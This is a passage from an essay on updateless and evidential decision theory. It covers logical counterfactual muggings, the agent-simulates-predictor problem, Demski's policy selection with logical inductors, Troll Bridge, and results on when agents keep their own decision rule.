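The commenter claimed that this rule never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which should take much of the danger out of commitment races, where each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other will do. The commenter also claimed that the rule preserves cooperation in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in the real world. The commenter accepted that the agent would do badly in a world full of logical counterfactual muggings, but saw no reason to expect such a world. The commenter saw some appeal in treating logical and empirical uncertainty alike, but was "horrified by the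 mess" that comes from ignoring one's own calculations.

### How the agent does in the standard problems

The three agents in this table all follow EDT and differ only in what they update on.

| Problem | Updates on everything | Updates on calculations only | Updates on nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma with an exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | One box |
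| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keeps the fare | Pays | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Logical counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The proposal differs from full UDT only in the last row. It is an incomplete decision theory because it specifies which information an agent uses but not what else she supposes would change if she acted differently. The cooperation in the first row comes from EDT because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, declining to update on observations makes no difference in any game where an agent and her twin each choose once without seeing anything.

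In the last row, the agent fails to pay only if Omega would have used the same digit in every world that her prior allows. If Omega picked the *position* of the digit at random, she learned the position by observation, so she does not update on it. She pays, as she would with a coin, even though she has calculated this particular digit.

A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* made a similar point about Dai's paperclip maximiser, which a staple maximiser asks to hand over control of a universe. The reader argued that Omega presumably plays the same game in many other worlds with the roles reversed, so the paperclip maximiser should hand over control for the sake of paperclips in those worlds, whether or not the game involves a digit of pi. This argument depends only on uncertainty about which world one is in, and that uncertainty remains if one updates on calculations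 but not on observations.

### Why she cannot calculate an exact copy's choice

An agent who uses all her calculations might seem likely to work out that her copy will cooperate and then defect against it.

She cannot get that far by simulation. Suppose her program takes T steps to reach a decision. Running the copy to the end would take T steps, and using the result would take at least one more. Her program would then take at least T + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it takes T.

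A proof about the program can be much shorter than a run of it, so she might look for one. A proof that the copy will cooperate wouldn't help her cheat, because it would also prove that she will cooperate. Suppose instead that she searches for a proof that the copy will defect, and defects if she finds one, since defecting is the best reply to a defector. Then it is provable that if the program provably defects, it defects. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, the program provably defects. She finds the proof, so she and her copy both defect and get 1 each.

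Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that avoids this trap. It looks for proofs of the form "if the program takes this act, the result is that", beginning with the best result, and takes the first act for which it finds one. Suppose it could prove that it would *not* take some act. Then it could also prove that this act leads to the best result, because anything follows from a false premise, and it would take the act, contradicting the first proof. So if its axioms are consistent, no such proof exists, and the agent cannot learn its choice before making it.

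This design relies on proofs and does not extend easily to problems that involve chance. If an agent gives an act a probability of zero, she cannot calculate how likely each outcome would be if she took it, because she would have to divide by zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same difficulty for any agent that knows its own source code well enough to foresee its act. The proposal therefore needs an exception, so that the agent uses all her calculations except those about the choice she is about to make.

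The exception protects cooperation with an exact copy, but not with a weaker one. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over an exact copy, and that this control should fall off sharply for approximate models and merely similar agents. An agent who updates on her calculations has a further problem if her partner runs a shortened version of her reasoning, because she can run that version to the end and learn its choice before making her own.

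### Agent simulates predictor

In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the player has more computing power than the predictor. She works out its prediction before she chooses, and so learns whether the opaque box is full or empty. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case, so she takes both.

The predictor cannot follow her long calculation, but it only has to recognize that she will take both boxes whatever the result. It leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000. If she had lacked the computing power to do the calculation, her choice would still have been evidence about what was in the box, so she would have taken only the opaque box and received $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more.

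*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal model, based on earlier work by Vladimir Slepnev, in which both sides search for proofs. The predictor uses the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger than Peano arithmetic, but it can search only for proofs up to a certain length. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, with no limit on proof length. She looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first act for which she finds a proof.

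1. The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can reproduce all of it and establish whether the box is full.
2. If it is full, she finds a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both.
3. If it is empty, she finds no proof for either of the two largest sums. She then finds one that taking both boxes yields $1,000, and takes both.
4. The predictor has a short proof of steps 1 to 3, so it predicts that she will take both and leaves the box empty.

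The outcome changes if the agent and the predictor swap methods, so that the agent has the stronger axioms and the limited search, and the predictor has the weaker axioms, Peano arithmetic, and the unlimited search. The agent can no longer reproduce the predictor's work, but she can prove from her axioms that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. This gives her a short proof that the predictor will expect her to take one box if and only if she does, from which she proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. She finds no proof that another choice yields more, so she takes the one box, which the predictor has filled.

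She succeeds in the version where she reasons about how the prediction depends on her choice. In the other, she calculates the prediction itself, and once she has done so, it no longer seems to depend on anything she does.

One reader of the post suggested that the losing agent might be right to take both boxes, because her axioms cannot show that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The same reader still found it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box yields nothing but cannot prove that it yields a million. One could also object that the problem is rigged, and one of the posts listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page asks whether it is "fair". The problem passes the fairness test that Yudkowsky and Soares use, since the predictor responds only to the act it expects and not to the reasoning behind it.

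This case is worse for the proposal than logical counterfactual mugging, the only drawback the commenter mentioned. An agent who refuses to pay Omega at least keeps her $100. In agent simulates predictor, the agent gains nothing by using her calculation, and Demski uses this problem as the example of a case where declining to update is pure gain.

An agent who can decide whether to do the calculation can still get the million. Before she begins, she can foresee that agents who calculate find the box empty and those who decline find it full, so she declines and takes one box. But then she has a reason to avoid thinking, and the proposal was supposed to remove such reasons. So she has to give up either clear thinking or the cooperation.

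Yudkowsky, replying to Soto, denied that a rational agent should ever need to stay ignorant. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and then do what its earlier self would have wanted. That answer works for an agent who can calculate the prediction and still take one box, but not for one who must act on everything she calculates.

### How often can one side calculate the other?

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, even a rough calculation can end cooperation. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an agent expects her partner to make the same choice as her with probability 0.8. She then does a calculation that correctly identifies her partner's move 90% of the time, whatever the two of them choose.

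| Result of her calculation | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| No calculation | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| Partner will cooperate | 2.92 | 3.77 |
| Partner will defect | 0.92 | 1.11 |

For example, if the result is "cooperate" and she defects, the probability that her partner cooperates is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

Defecting is then worth 0.69 × 5 + 0.31 × 1, or about 3.77. She would have cooperated without the calculation, but she defects whichever answer it gives. A partner who can foresee this will defect too, and each gets 1.

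This happens whenever her calculation is right more than about 87% of the time. Between 76% and 87%, she defects only if she expects her partner to cooperate. The required accuracy is much higher in Newcomb's problem because of the prizes. Against a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she would take both boxes whatever her calculation showed only if it were about 99.99% accurate.

People seldom calculate each other's choices this accurately. In the experiments with strangers, people guessed only somewhat better than chance, and they did it by watching and listening rather than calculating.

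Some predictors are much simpler. Neal considers one that sorts people by 20 yes-or-no attributes, which gives more than a million categories. If the attributes interact only in pairs, 231 numbers can describe how common each category is and how its members choose. Someone with those numbers could calculate in moments how often people in her category take one box. If she also knew how the predictor treated her category, and updated on all this, she would take both boxes.

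The proposal works well against this predictor. The player can learn those numbers only by observation, and she doesn't update on observations. Under her prior, taking one box is still evidence that people in her category tend to do so, so she takes one box if that evidence is strong enough. The same applies to the philosophy student on the game show, who knows from experience what her classmates choose.

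The agent-simulates-predictor problem therefore arises only with an unusual partner. The agent must be able to calculate the partner's move, and the partner must be able to predict how she will use the answer. This seems rare between people, though nobody has measured how often it happens. It is more plausible when one side is a short program with public code, or when the two sides differ greatly in computing power. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If the agent could also calculate the programmers' choice, using that calculation would undermine the cooperation.

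### Where does calculating end and observing begin?

Soto first objected that there is no sharp boundary between calculations and observations. He appealed to the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* attacked the distinction between *analytic* truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and *synthetic* truths, which hold because of how the world is ("some bachelors are tall"). Quine thought that a person's beliefs form a web and are tested against experience together, not one by one. Experience could lead someone to revise any of them, including logic and mathematics, although people give those up last.

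If Quine is right, no list of subjects can separate what an agent should update on from what she should not. Soto was unsure whether this philosophical difficulty would matter in practice, and he assumed for the sake of argument that all sufficiently advanced agents would classify information in the same way.

The commenter answered by describing a machine with a prior over universes and a channel through which it receives observations. The machine does not update its prior on anything that comes through the channel, but it does update on its own internal calculations. This rule sorts information by its source rather than its subject, so the agent can follow it without knowing which truths are analytic. A third participant added that calculation could in principle settle every logical question, because each has only one possible answer, but an agent cannot calculate which of several consistent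 worlds she is in.

This is a good reply to Quine, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend on how she learned a fact, which seems irrelevant. Suppose Omega asks her for $100 because a digit is even. She refuses if she calculated the digit in her head, but pays if she read it off a calculator, because then it counts as an observation. An artificial agent that sends a calculation to another computer would have to decide whether the result counts as its own calculation or as an observation.

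She could exploit this difference in agent simulates predictor by asking a friend to work out the prediction and tell her. The friend's report is an observation, so she ignores it, takes one box and gets the million. If she worked out the prediction herself, she would update on it, take both boxes and get $1,000.

Classifying by subject instead would remove this oddity but has its own problems. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagined a safe that contains an ordinary fact about the world and whose combination anyone can find by solving a mathematical problem. Being ignorant of the contents feels just like being ignorant of the mathematics. Another reader contrasted calculators, whose displays carry information about abstract facts, with boxes, whose contents mostly carry information about which possible world an agent is in. That reader saw no clear line between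 them, because the classification depends on which worlds the agent's prior includes.

The commenter was not very worried about borderline cases and suggested that agents who classified them differently could discuss them. Discussion may be enough when both agents want to cooperate, but not when one gains by choosing how information reaches the other. *Embedded Agency* warns that a predictor can control an agent by choosing which predictions to reveal to it. An agent who updates only on calculations would ignore a prediction announced to her, but the predictor could instead give her a program to run.

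### Partners who follow a different rule

Soto also objected that other agents might not follow the rule even if everyone agreed on where to draw the line. If he were very sure that everyone else used their calculations, and could deter anyone who didn't, he would do the same. He thought this unlikely, because agents may start with different priors and make commitments before they have learned enough to agree. They also couldn't settle the matter by all using the correct decision theory, since the dispute is about which theory is correct. He still thought it very probable that nearly all deliberation is mostly safe in practice.

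The commenter accepted that some agents might well ignore their calculations, but asked for a game in which this would hurt the others. Soto was short of time, and the exchange ended without an example.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both receive nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that can simulate the human completely. The human reasons that the agent will foresee a 9 and settle for 1, and so writes 9. The agent does foresee the 9 and writes 1, because any larger number would leave it with nothing. The human therefore gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent is the better reasoner.

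An agent following the proposal would also write 1. If it had a reputation for writing 5 no matter what it calculated, the human would do best to write 5.

The same game shows why the rule might not last in a mixed population. Suppose that agents who use their calculations split the money evenly with one another, while stubborn agents always write 9. Let *x* be the share of stubborn agents. The average winnings are

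uses calculations: 5(1 − x) + 1x = 5 − 4x

stubborn: 9(1 − x) + 0x = 9 − 9x

The stubborn agents do better as long as they make up less than 80% of the population. If agents copy whichever kind is doing better, the stubborn share drifts towards 80%, where everyone averages $1.80. Everyone would have averaged $5 if all the agents had used their calculations. So an agent can have good reason to want everyone to follow the proposal without having a reason to follow it herself.

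Soto also used bargaining to answer the claim that logical counterfactual muggings are rare. He agreed that nobody is likely to meet Omega, but thought that dealings between several agents might often have the same structure. The commenter replied that the bargaining examples in Soto's essay seemed to support the opposite conclusion, since they showed agents making terrible decisions *because* they ignored what they could have worked out. Dai's paperclip and staple maximisers support Soto's case better. If the digit is the same in every world that the prior allows, an agent who uses her calculation keeps control and gets 10^10 paperclips, even though a swap had looked far better to both sides beforehand.

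### Committing before the calculation

The commenter also suggested that an agent who expected logical muggings could prepare for them, for example by building another agent that would pay. As with the successor program in Slepnev's argument, this works only while she doesn't know the digit. Once she has calculated that the digit is even, building such an agent would lose her $100 and gain her nothing.

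Soto objected that she would have to choose her commitments before she had thought much about anything, so she might choose badly. Waiting until she knows more doesn't help. If her procedure for deciding which information to use depends on all the information, she has already lost the advantage of not using it, and if it doesn't, she is being updateless.

Soares and Fallenstein find a similar limit in CDT. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will prepare for Newcomb-like problems that begin after the rewriting, but not for those that began earlier. In their example, a blackmailer obtains the agent's original code and uses it to predict whether the agent will give in. The agent then has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse, but it doesn't, because the rewrite cannot cause the blackmailer's copy to behave differently, even though the copy would reason the same way and make the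 same decision.

An agent who follows the proposal is in a similar position with mathematics. She can make commitments about digits she has not calculated, but she has no reason to make them about digits she already knows. If she takes the danger seriously, she will turn herself into an agent who ignores all further calculations when dealing with Omega, using her present beliefs as the logical prior. An agent who expects many logical muggings therefore has reason to stop following the proposal.

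The commenter accepted this and said that precommitment was never meant as a complete solution. An EDT agent in a world full of transparent boxes would also look for ways to bind herself. The commenter was willing to lose some value, and to hold a theory that fails some tests it would ideally pass, to be able to think freely.

### How common would logical muggings have to be?

Whether that is a good bargain depends partly on how often the losses occur. Suppose an agent who ignores her calculations loses an average of *c* dollars in each ordinary decision by acting on early beliefs. An agent who uses her calculations avoids that loss, but gives up $4,950 in each logical mugging, as valued from the prior. If a share *m* of all decisions are logical muggings, ignoring calculations is better when

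4,950 × m > c × (1 − m)

which means that *m* must be above c / (c + 4,950).

To estimate *c*, suppose each ordinary decision is between two options, one worth $100 more than the other, and a calculation would show which.

| How often early beliefs pick the better option | Average loss, *c* | Logical muggings needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 | 1 decision in 100 |
| 90% | $10 | 1 decision in 496 |
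| 99% | $1 | 1 decision in 4,951 |

Almost no one faces a logical mugging as often as once every few hundred decisions, so on these figures the commenter's trade-off looks good. It would look worse if ordinary bargaining often had the same structure as a logical mugging, as Soto suspects it does.

The table also makes UDT look worse than it is. An updateless agent can adopt a policy of calculating and using the result wherever that looks useful from her prior. The agent that Slepnev and Christiano designed would calculate a digit to win a simple bet on it, and still pay Omega. Such an agent loses money only when her early beliefs mislead her about which results to use, so the last row may describe her better than the first. But an early mistake about a commitment could cost far more than $100.

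The $4,950 figure can also be questioned, because it averages over answers that seemed possible before anyone calculated the digit. In the cases where the proposal fails, Omega uses the same digit in every world that the prior allows. If that digit is even, no version of the agent collects the prize in any consistent world. Someone who gives no weight to impossible worlds will therefore count refusing as a gain of $100, and will not consider the proposal bad however many logical muggings the agent faces.

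That reply does not cover agent simulates predictor, in which the agent who calculates ends up poorer in the actual world. With the usual prizes, each such case costs her $999,000, about as much as 202 logical muggings. Even at the $50 loss in the first row, one such case in about 20,000 decisions would cancel the benefit of using her calculations. At the stakes of the Prisoner's Dilemma, she loses only 2 points each time, so such cases would have to be much more frequent to cancel that benefit. An agent could also avoid most of these losses by *policy selection*, which means choosing a policy after limited calculation and letting it determine how she uses later results.

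## How much should an agent calculate before it fixes its policy?

An agent who fixes her policy before doing any mathematics has almost nothing to base it on, but if she waits until she has finished calculating, she already knows the facts that make cooperation fail. To stop partway, she needs usable probabilities for statements she has neither proved nor refuted. A *logical inductor*, a kind of program that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, can supply them.

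### A market in mathematical statements

The standard reason for keeping one's probabilities consistent is that inconsistent ones expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets she would accept although together they are certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes a bookie who knows no more than the bettor, since anyone can lose to a better-informed bookie. In mathematics it is unclear what counts as knowing no more. A person who knows the axioms of arithmetic already has everything she needs to find the 10,000th digit of pi, but a bookie with a faster computer will find it first and can win bets against her. Logical induction therefore requires only that her probabilities not be easy to exploit.

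A logical inductor works like a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are simple programs, each with its own way of betting. As the market runs, a separate process keeps proving theorems, and traders who bet well gain money and therefore more influence on prices. By definition, no reasonably fast trader can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

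Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of pi is even" at 60 cents for one distant digit after another, although only about half of them are even. A trader who sells a share each time gains 10 cents on average, and its winnings grow without limit. That would break the condition, so the price has to move towards 50 cents. Once the market has run long enough to calculate a particular digit, the price moves close to $1 if the digit is even and close to zero if it is odd.

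The condition constrains prices only in the long run. After a few steps, the prices can be almost anything, because the traders have not had time to correct them.

### Garrabrant's two obstacles

The most direct way to use a logical inductor is to run it for as long as possible, read off the expected reward of each act given that the agent takes it, and choose the act with the highest. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes two ways this goes wrong.

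One problem is that the agent never sees the results of acts she doesn't take. Suppose she can take $5 or $10, and a trader who holds most of the market's wealth bets that if she takes the $10 she will somehow get nothing. She trusts the prices and takes the $5. The bet is void unless she takes the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time, and she may go on taking the $5 forever. Readers of Garrabrant's post replied that this case can be fixed by making the prices consistent with basic logic and everything already proved, but that fix does not help when the agent has to learn from experience what her acts lead to.

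She could instead explore by occasionally choosing an act at random. This teaches her that $10 is more than $5. But an act taken at random differs from the same act taken on purpose, because nobody can predict the random one. Suppose she also receives a bonus of $100 multiplied by the market's probability that she will take the $5. An agent who reliably takes the $5 gets $105, and one who reliably takes the $10 gets $10. When she explores, the market's probability doesn't depend on which act she randomly picks, so the bonus stays the same and the $10 always brings $5 more. She therefore learns to take the $10 and loses the bonus. The learning programs that Bell and colleagues studied drift towards two-boxing for much the same reason.

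Exploration also spoils cooperation. Suppose an agent starts out cooperating with a partner who tries to imitate her. The partner can't foresee her random defections and still cooperates, so each defection earns her more than cooperating would have. She learns to defect, and the partner learns to expect this and defects too.

Garrabrant's other obstacle is that the agent cannot set aside what she has calculated. Suppose she knows a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a powerful predictor does not know it. She again chooses between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, she gets a further $100 provided the predictor expects that she would have taken the $5 on a 0. When she sees a 1, what she would have done on a 0 is out of her hands. When she sees a 0, the prediction makes no difference to her. She therefore always takes the $10 and averages $10. Taking the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1 would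 average

½ × 5 + ½ × (10 + 100) = $57.50

This has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, and Garrabrant thinks it comes up all the time. For example, someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question, even though this hurts her socially, so that her refusal reveals nothing when she does have a secret.

A UDT agent would solve this by going back to her prior and choosing a policy from there. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its later prices come from further trading rather than from conditioning the early prices on something the market has observed. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), by Abram Demski, asks whether a good account of untaken acts would also yield a substitute for updatelessness, and offers a tentative one. But nobody had a good account of untaken acts, so Demski's next proposal did without it.

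### Demski's algorithm

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski uses an early stage of the market in place of a prior. Suppose the agent can run her market for *n* steps before she has to act, and let f(n) be a smaller number that grows with *n*.

1. She runs the market for f(n) steps.
2. She considers a list of policies. Each is a program that takes the market's prices at step *n* as input and returns an act.
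3. Using the prices at step f(n), she estimates the reward she will get *given* that she uses each policy, and picks the policy with the highest estimate.
4. She runs the market on to step *n* and does whatever the chosen policy assigns to the prices she finds there.

In symbols, with E_f(n) for an expectation at the early prices and P_n for the later prices, she chooses the policy π that maximises

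E_f(n)(u | she uses π)

and then takes the act π(P_n). The later prices play the part that observations play in UDT. She can still use everything she calculates, because one of the policies on the list is "take the act that looks best at step *n*". She adopts that policy whenever it looks best early on, which it usually will.

Two details make this work. First, the agent occasionally picks a policy at random, which gives her evidence about policies she would not otherwise use. A predictor who runs the market for longer than f(n) steps can foresee these random picks, which may avoid the problems caused by unforeseeable exploration. Second, her list of policies grows slowly. If she compared many badly estimated policies, the top-ranked one would tend to be one whose value she had overestimated. When the list grows slowly, a trader can profit by betting that the top-ranked policies are overpriced,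 and this corrects the error.

### What the algorithm does in the standard problems

In logical counterfactual mugging, the agent pays if the digit is too hard for the early market. The early price does not have to be exactly 50 cents. With Nesov's sums, and *e* for the early price of "the digit is even", a policy of paying is worth

10,000 × (1 − e) − 100 × e

which is positive as long as *e* is below about 0.99. By step *n* she knows that the digit is even, but she has already chosen a policy that pays.

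The algorithm also takes one box in the agent simulates predictor problem. With logical inductors, the predictor's stronger axioms are no longer a separate advantage, because a market that runs long enough learns to assign their results high probabilities. Demski therefore gives the predictor a market that runs for more than f(n) steps but fewer than *n*. The predictor can repeat the agent's first f(n) steps, find out which policy she chose and respond to it. She chooses before she knows the prediction, while her early prices still connect it with her policy.

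If the predictor puts in money in proportion to its confidence that she will take one box, she always takes one box. If it puts in the full million whenever its confidence reaches 95%, she does slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time, averaging about $1,000,050.

Demski adds a problem in which a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but she prefers planting them to never existing. This resembles Parfit's hitchhiker. The algorithm plants the flowers if the early market has not yet settled whether the agent exists. That condition is easily broken, because a designer might reasonably begin by giving the market a description of the agent's code or her sensory input, and she could then infer that she exists before choosing a policy.

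In XOR blackmail, a reliable predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money. It sends the letter only if either a rare disaster has struck her or she will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An agent who updates on the letter may reason that paying is good news, since it means there has been no disaster. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and costs $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000.

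would pay: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −$10,990

would refuse: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,000

Her policy affects when the letter arrives but not how often disaster strikes, so she refuses to pay if she follows the algorithm. The algorithm therefore does not require paying every time a predictor asks for money.

Demski is much less sure about the Prisoner's Dilemma. A plausible outcome is a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects its partner to. If two NicerBots each add 5 percentage points and start by expecting cooperation half the time, they reach full cooperation after ten rounds of adjusting to each other.

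The agents may not stay at full mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner who cooperates 95% of the time still gets full cooperation from NicerBot, and averages 3.10 while NicerBot averages 2.85. Demski guesses that such agents would hover near mutual cooperation, assuming both choose a policy at about the same stage of their calculations. The outcome could be very different if they don't.

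### Troll Bridge

Demski's post claims in its title to solve most problems, and the exception is Troll Bridge. In this problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if she crosses as a random exploration, but not if she crosses because she judged it best. If crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 0 and an explosion −10, she should cross.

An agent who begins with a low opinion of bridges will cross only when she explores. The bridge then explodes every time, which confirms her opinion. That could be put down to bad luck with her early beliefs, but Demski gives a proof sketch, mostly due to Sam Eisenstat, in which even an agent with good early beliefs ends up refusing to cross:

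1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. Suppose the agent crosses all the same. A market that has found the proof gives crossing a very low value, so she cannot have crossed because it looked best.
3. She must therefore be exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So *if* there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.
5. The agent can prove step 4. By Löb's theorem, she can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and from that point on she stays put unless she is exploring.

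Löb's theorem allowed two FairBots to cooperate because each acted on a proof of something good, but here the agent acts on a proof of something bad and thereby makes it true. Choosing the policy earlier only delays the problem, because the early market will eventually find the proof as long as f(n) keeps growing. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail but was fairly sure of the conclusion. The failure seems to come from policy selection's use of conditional expectations, which it shares with EDT, rather than from the choice of when to stop.

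### When should the agent stop?

In the other problems, the outcome depends on f(n). For example, suppose the market learns the *k*th digit of pi at step *k*, and its prices become sensible after 1,000 steps.

| f(n) | Early steps when *n* is 1,000,000 | Earliest digit for which she pays | Total steps needed before her policy rests on sensible prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/2 | 500,000 | 500,001st | 2,000 |
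| √n | 1,000 | 1,001st | 1,000,000 |
| log₂ n | about 20 | about the 20th | about 10³⁰¹ |

The agent in the last row pays Omega even for quite easy digits, but no computer will ever run long enough for her to choose a policy sensibly. The agent in the first row soon has good beliefs, but she refuses to pay for half a million digits. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent who pays for easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. The results also cover only what happens as *n* grows without limit, so an agent with a particular computer and a particular decision can't use them to work out where to stop.

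One reader suggested letting an earlier market, at step f(f(n)), decide how to use the market at step f(n). This only moves the question back a stage, since the earlier market has even cruder prices. Another reader thought it better to follow human intuitions about which facts to ignore, because an AI system that ignores too much may hand control to beings that people do not think exist, and one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

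Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick", though one that solved more problems than any other trick then known. Each stage of the market gives a different picture of how the reward depends on the agent's policy, and there is no special reason to think any one stage is correct. After step f(n), the agent also cannot reconsider *which policy to use*, although the one she chose may be clever enough to imitate better ones.

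### Updating on whatever Omega holds fixed

By 2018, some researchers doubted that anyone could achieve more than this, or would want to. Their main reason was that Omega's editing, already difficult in an ordinary program, is harder in a logical inductor, where many traders may calculate the same digit in heavily disguised ways. Omega might find and alter the wealthiest traders' calculations in one inductor but miss them in another, so two inductors that make the same choices in reality could get different rewards. Omega would then be rewarding how an agent thinks rather than what she does. This objection doesn't apply to the version of the problem that relies on timing, because Omega edits nothing there.

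A second argument from the same period is about which information an agent should use before choosing her policy. Omega will give the agent $2 if a bit is 1, but only if she would have paid $1 had it been 0. She may first look at a clue that matches the bit 75% of the time.

ignore the clue and always pay: ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = $0.50

pay only if the clue is 1: ½ × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) + ½ × 0 = $0.625

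She gains by looking at the clue if Omega holds it fixed when considering what she would have done. If Omega lets the clue vary with the bit, she should choose her policy before she looks.

Demski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a coin of unknown bias. Omega asks for $10 on heads, and on tails pays $100 to agents who would have paid on heads. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega bases the reward on what she would have done after *those same tosses*, a UDT agent uses them and pays only if the chance of heads given those tosses is below 10/11. If she starts with every bias equally likely, ten practice heads in a row are enough to make her refuse. If Omega instead averages what she would have done over all the practice tosses she might have seen, she ignores the ones she saw and pays. She never updates her prior in either case, but in the first she behaves as if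 she had.

So an agent should calculate whatever her partner's reasoning about her takes as given, and leave the rest out of her choice of policy. This rule is better than any fixed f(n), but she can apply it only if she knows how her partner reasons, and finding that out may take a lot of calculation.

### Attempts to give UDT a mathematical prior

Martín Soto and Demski's 2023 report on logically updateless decisions set out extra conditions that a logical inductor would have to meet before an agent could use it for UDT. Soto explains that they wanted, among other things, an agent who never needs to make commitments because she already acts as if she had made them. Demski and colleagues judge that the report's version of UDT was "not a very good one", and it did not lead to a proof that such an agent would keep her own decision rule.

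One difficulty is the size of what the policy must respond to. A policy assigns an act to each observation when the agent observes the world. When she calculates instead, the closest thing to an observation is her complete list of prices at some later step. But at any step the market has priced only finitely many statements, and a statement that spells out a complete list of later prices is far longer than any of them. The agent therefore has no meaningful probabilities for the lists her policy is supposed to respond to.

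Eisenstat's unpublished answer was to add rules for these very long statements, so that each change in the market's prices counts as an ordinary update on the new price list. This gives UDT something to treat as an observation. Soto proposed a further rule, that an agent who believes something of every number should also believe it of each particular number, however long the statement about that number is. It is still a conjecture that rules like these are enough.

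### Which agents would keep their own decision rule?

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues ask when a UDT agent would not want to rewrite herself. They set aside the question of where her prior comes from. A property *tiles* if an agent who has it is not motivated to change it.

In the version of UDT where an agent chooses her whole policy at once, it is easy to show that she never strictly prefers to rewrite herself, assuming fairness. Fairness means that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting herself, there is another in which she only pretends to do so and then behaves exactly as her rewritten self would have. For example, a robot could pretend to alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, then act as the altered robot would. By fairness, the two policies have the same value.

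Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent who settles everything in one enormous calculation doesn't have to trust her later self. A useful theorem would let her trust decisions that she can't foresee in detail. Demski had made the same point in *Seeking Collaborators* about an approach that gives agents a kind of prophecy, arguing that it is easy to trust someone when you can predict everything they will do, but that real agents can't predict this much.

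They therefore turn to Dai's original version, which chooses each act separately and has a known problem with self-coordination. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice. On the second press she doesn't remember the first, but she always has a note of which press she is making. She gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If she thinks her other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, she presses red. An agent with this problem has a reason to rewrite herself, so any theorem has to exclude it.

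The main theorem shows that she does not strictly prefer any act of self-modification, given five assumptions:

- The environment is fair, in a more fine-grained sense than before.
- Each modification changes her response to only one observation and cannot set off further modifications.
- She expects her later choice to do at least as well as the best act available, even before she knows which act that is.
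- She expects her separate choices to fit together.
- She knows which decision rule she follows.

The third assumption is the weakest. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. An agent with limited time to calculate usually cannot know that, and the work was meant to address such agents. The theorem shows that nothing in UDT itself forces an agent to abandon it, but it does not yet apply to an agent that runs a logical inductor.

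*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax that third assumption. According to the paper, if the agent's estimate can fall short by some amount ε, rewriting herself can look better by at most ε, and under suitable conditions learning drives the average shortfall to zero. One version of the result assumes that her choice in one situation is no evidence about her choice in another. This is a strong assumption here, because such evidence gave an EDT agent a selfish reason to pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The alternative is to require her to explore, which may bring back the first of Garrabrant's obstacles.

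In working notes on a different sequel, Demski (2025) credits Garrabrant with the idea of letting separate instances of a UDT agent communicate. The first proof sketch was wrong.

### What if the prior is bad?

Even if an agent would keep her decision rule, she may have chosen it because of foolish beliefs. A critic of UDT argued in 2025 that ignoring one's calculations makes this danger much worse, because an agent might follow a stupid strategy forever after being wrong once about mathematics. The critic also found no agreement on how far back she should go. Some predictors may have examined her design before she existed, when she knew nothing.

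The critic proposed instead that the agent use EDT to choose a policy based on everything she knows now, and commit to it immediately. She would then do well in the Newcomb-like problems she can foresee. This resembles policy selection with the present moment as the stopping point, and it has a similar weakness, since an agent who is free to rewrite herself from her first moment might make her most important commitments when she knows least. The critic replied that giving a newborn agent that power is unsafe under any decision theory.

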